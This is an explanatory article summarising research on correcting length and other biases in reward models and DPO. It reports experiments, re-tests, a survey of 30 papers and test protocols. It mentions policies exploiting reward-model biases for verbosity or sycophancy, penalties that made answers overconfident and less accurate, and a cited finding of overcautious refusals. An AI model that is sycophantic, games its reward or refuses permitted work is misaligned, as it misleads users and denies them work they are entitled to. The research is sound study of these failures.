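To find out what a correction did, developers can train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compare the two policies' averages for quality and several other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by exactly these measurements. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and listing the features that matter, since the result does not cover unmeasured features.

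If the test answers come from the starting model, developers can estimate a trained policy's averages without training it. They weight each answer by exp(r/β), as in the covariance theorem. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The argument extends to DPO because every policy is the ideal policy for its own implicit reward. If developers correct that implicit reward directly and optimise the result, the impossibility theorem applies to any test that, like RewardBench, depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare. Most DPO corrections change the loss or the data and train a new policy. The formal proof doesn't cover these corrections, because it requires a fixed change to the reward that can be applied to different starting models, but Lamparth and colleagues expect the same blind spot. The result about measuring policies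 does cover them, since it compares two policies regardless of how they were trained.

### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty level, for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where they answered in their own words and stated their confidence, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

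| Training | Tokens per answer | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Penalty of 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policies became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Their stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with the score for this falling from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Tracking only length and MMLU would not have revealed the problems.

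The loss of accuracy is clearer than the shift towards confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score low, but they didn't check whether the reward for confidence caused the change.

The penalty of 8 may also have been far stronger than the bias it was supposed to remove. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The penalty of 4 returned answers to about their original length, and the accompanying drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. The penalty of 8 cut answers well below their original length. The experiment is good evidence that an excessive penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that a well-sized one does.

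Sycophancy did not change significantly, but it may still be worth tracking because sycophantic answers can be either shorter or longer than others. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on the model and the data.

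The training experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It measured accuracy on quiz questions rather than on the kind of prompt used in training. Lamparth and colleagues cite some support from Miao and colleagues, who found that PPO with a length penalty led to overcautious refusals in three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but that evidence is qualitative.

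The paper reports no equivalent DPO run. In the ideal case, DPO with Park and colleagues' length term produces the same policy as training on an explicit reward with a length penalty, so the same damage is possible. Repeating the experiment using DPO, with the same starting model and prompts and with the same reward model labelling the pairs, would test this directly.

### Re-testing published corrections

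Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One, Huang and colleagues' calibration, subtracts the typical reward at each length. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes from the reward model's hidden representation a direction that separates long answers from short ones. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction.

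The calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all AlpacaEval answers were pooled. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. This is probably because the calibration uses a single curve for all prompts, and so treats differences between prompts as a length bonus.

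The table gives the within-prompt correlation and the length-controlled win rate of the newly selected answers against the uncorrected reward model's selections. A win rate above 50 per cent means the correction helped.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
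| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. It had the opposite effect on school maths questions, where all four newer reward models ended up with a stronger preference for long answers than any of them had before. Average accuracy there fell only from 62.1 to 61.2 per cent, but the worst-affected reward model lost 3.6 points. Removing the direction worked better overall, though it produced the largest loss in the table. The correlation for the reward model with that loss moved almost to zero while its selections got worse, so even a test within prompts can't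 show that a correction worked.

Most of these differences are small, and best-of-64 selection is only a rough substitute for training a policy. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method that did better. Huang and colleagues' DPO policies gained much more from the calibration than the re-test suggests. The results therefore show that a correction's effect depends on the reward model and the prompts, but they do not show that calibration generally fails.

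### Thirty papers without enough evidence

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to certify that its correction had succeeded. For five of the papers, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, although for Huang and colleagues' and Fein and colleagues' methods that evidence comes from the re-test above. Another of the five, Park and colleagues' length term for DPO, lowered the win rate on the Reddit summaries from about 56 to 45 per cent at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues described the change as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

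Twelve more papers report that the correction improved a trained policy or its selected answers, but they don't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. No paper in the survey measured the confidence of the resulting answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

Many of the corrections may have worked despite these gaps in the evidence. The usual evidence for them is length-controlled win rates, which are based on the policies' own answers, but a single win rate can't show whether confidence or sycophancy also changed.

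### A test protocol for each method

This protocol draws on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations and on the differences between the two methods. For either method, developers should first set aside pairs with trusted labels and decide which features to track. A reasonable minimum is length, stated confidence, hedging, sycophancy, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own style. For each feature they can vary without changing quality, they should then write roughly 200 matched pairs, using several wordings because DPO may have learned only particular words. With 200 pairs, a preference near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Developers should measure quality with known answers or human raters, since the judge that labelled the data would reward its own biases again.

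For an explicit reward model, the first three steps need no policy training:

1. Score the matched pairs and record the average difference for each feature, along with the standard deviation of the reward on a fixed set of answers.
2. Apply the correction and repeat the measurements, comparing only answers to the same prompt. If the standard deviation has changed, rescale the reward or adjust β.
3. Run best-of-N with the original and the corrected reward, using starting models from at least two families. Compare the quality of the selected answers and every tracked feature.
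4. Train policies briefly with PPO or GRPO on both rewards, with several random seeds, and make the same comparison at equal KL divergence from the starting model.
5. If quality falls, try a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If a weaker version improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

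With DPO, every comparison needs at least two trained policies, so it makes sense to begin with a small share of the pairs:

1. Train one policy with the original data and loss and another with the correction, keeping the reference model, β and random seeds the same.
2. Score the matched pairs with each policy's implicit reward and divide the differences by β to see how far training has shifted the odds.
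3. Let both policies answer new prompts, then compare quality and every tracked feature in their answers. This can reveal a bias towards words that the matched pairs didn't contain.
4. Train the uncorrected version again with a larger β until its answers are as short as the corrected policy's. If its quality is just as good, the correction adds nothing that a stronger KL penalty wouldn't.
5. If quality falls or another bias grows, weaken the correction or change the data, then retrain. Repeat the final comparison with the full data and a starting model from another family.
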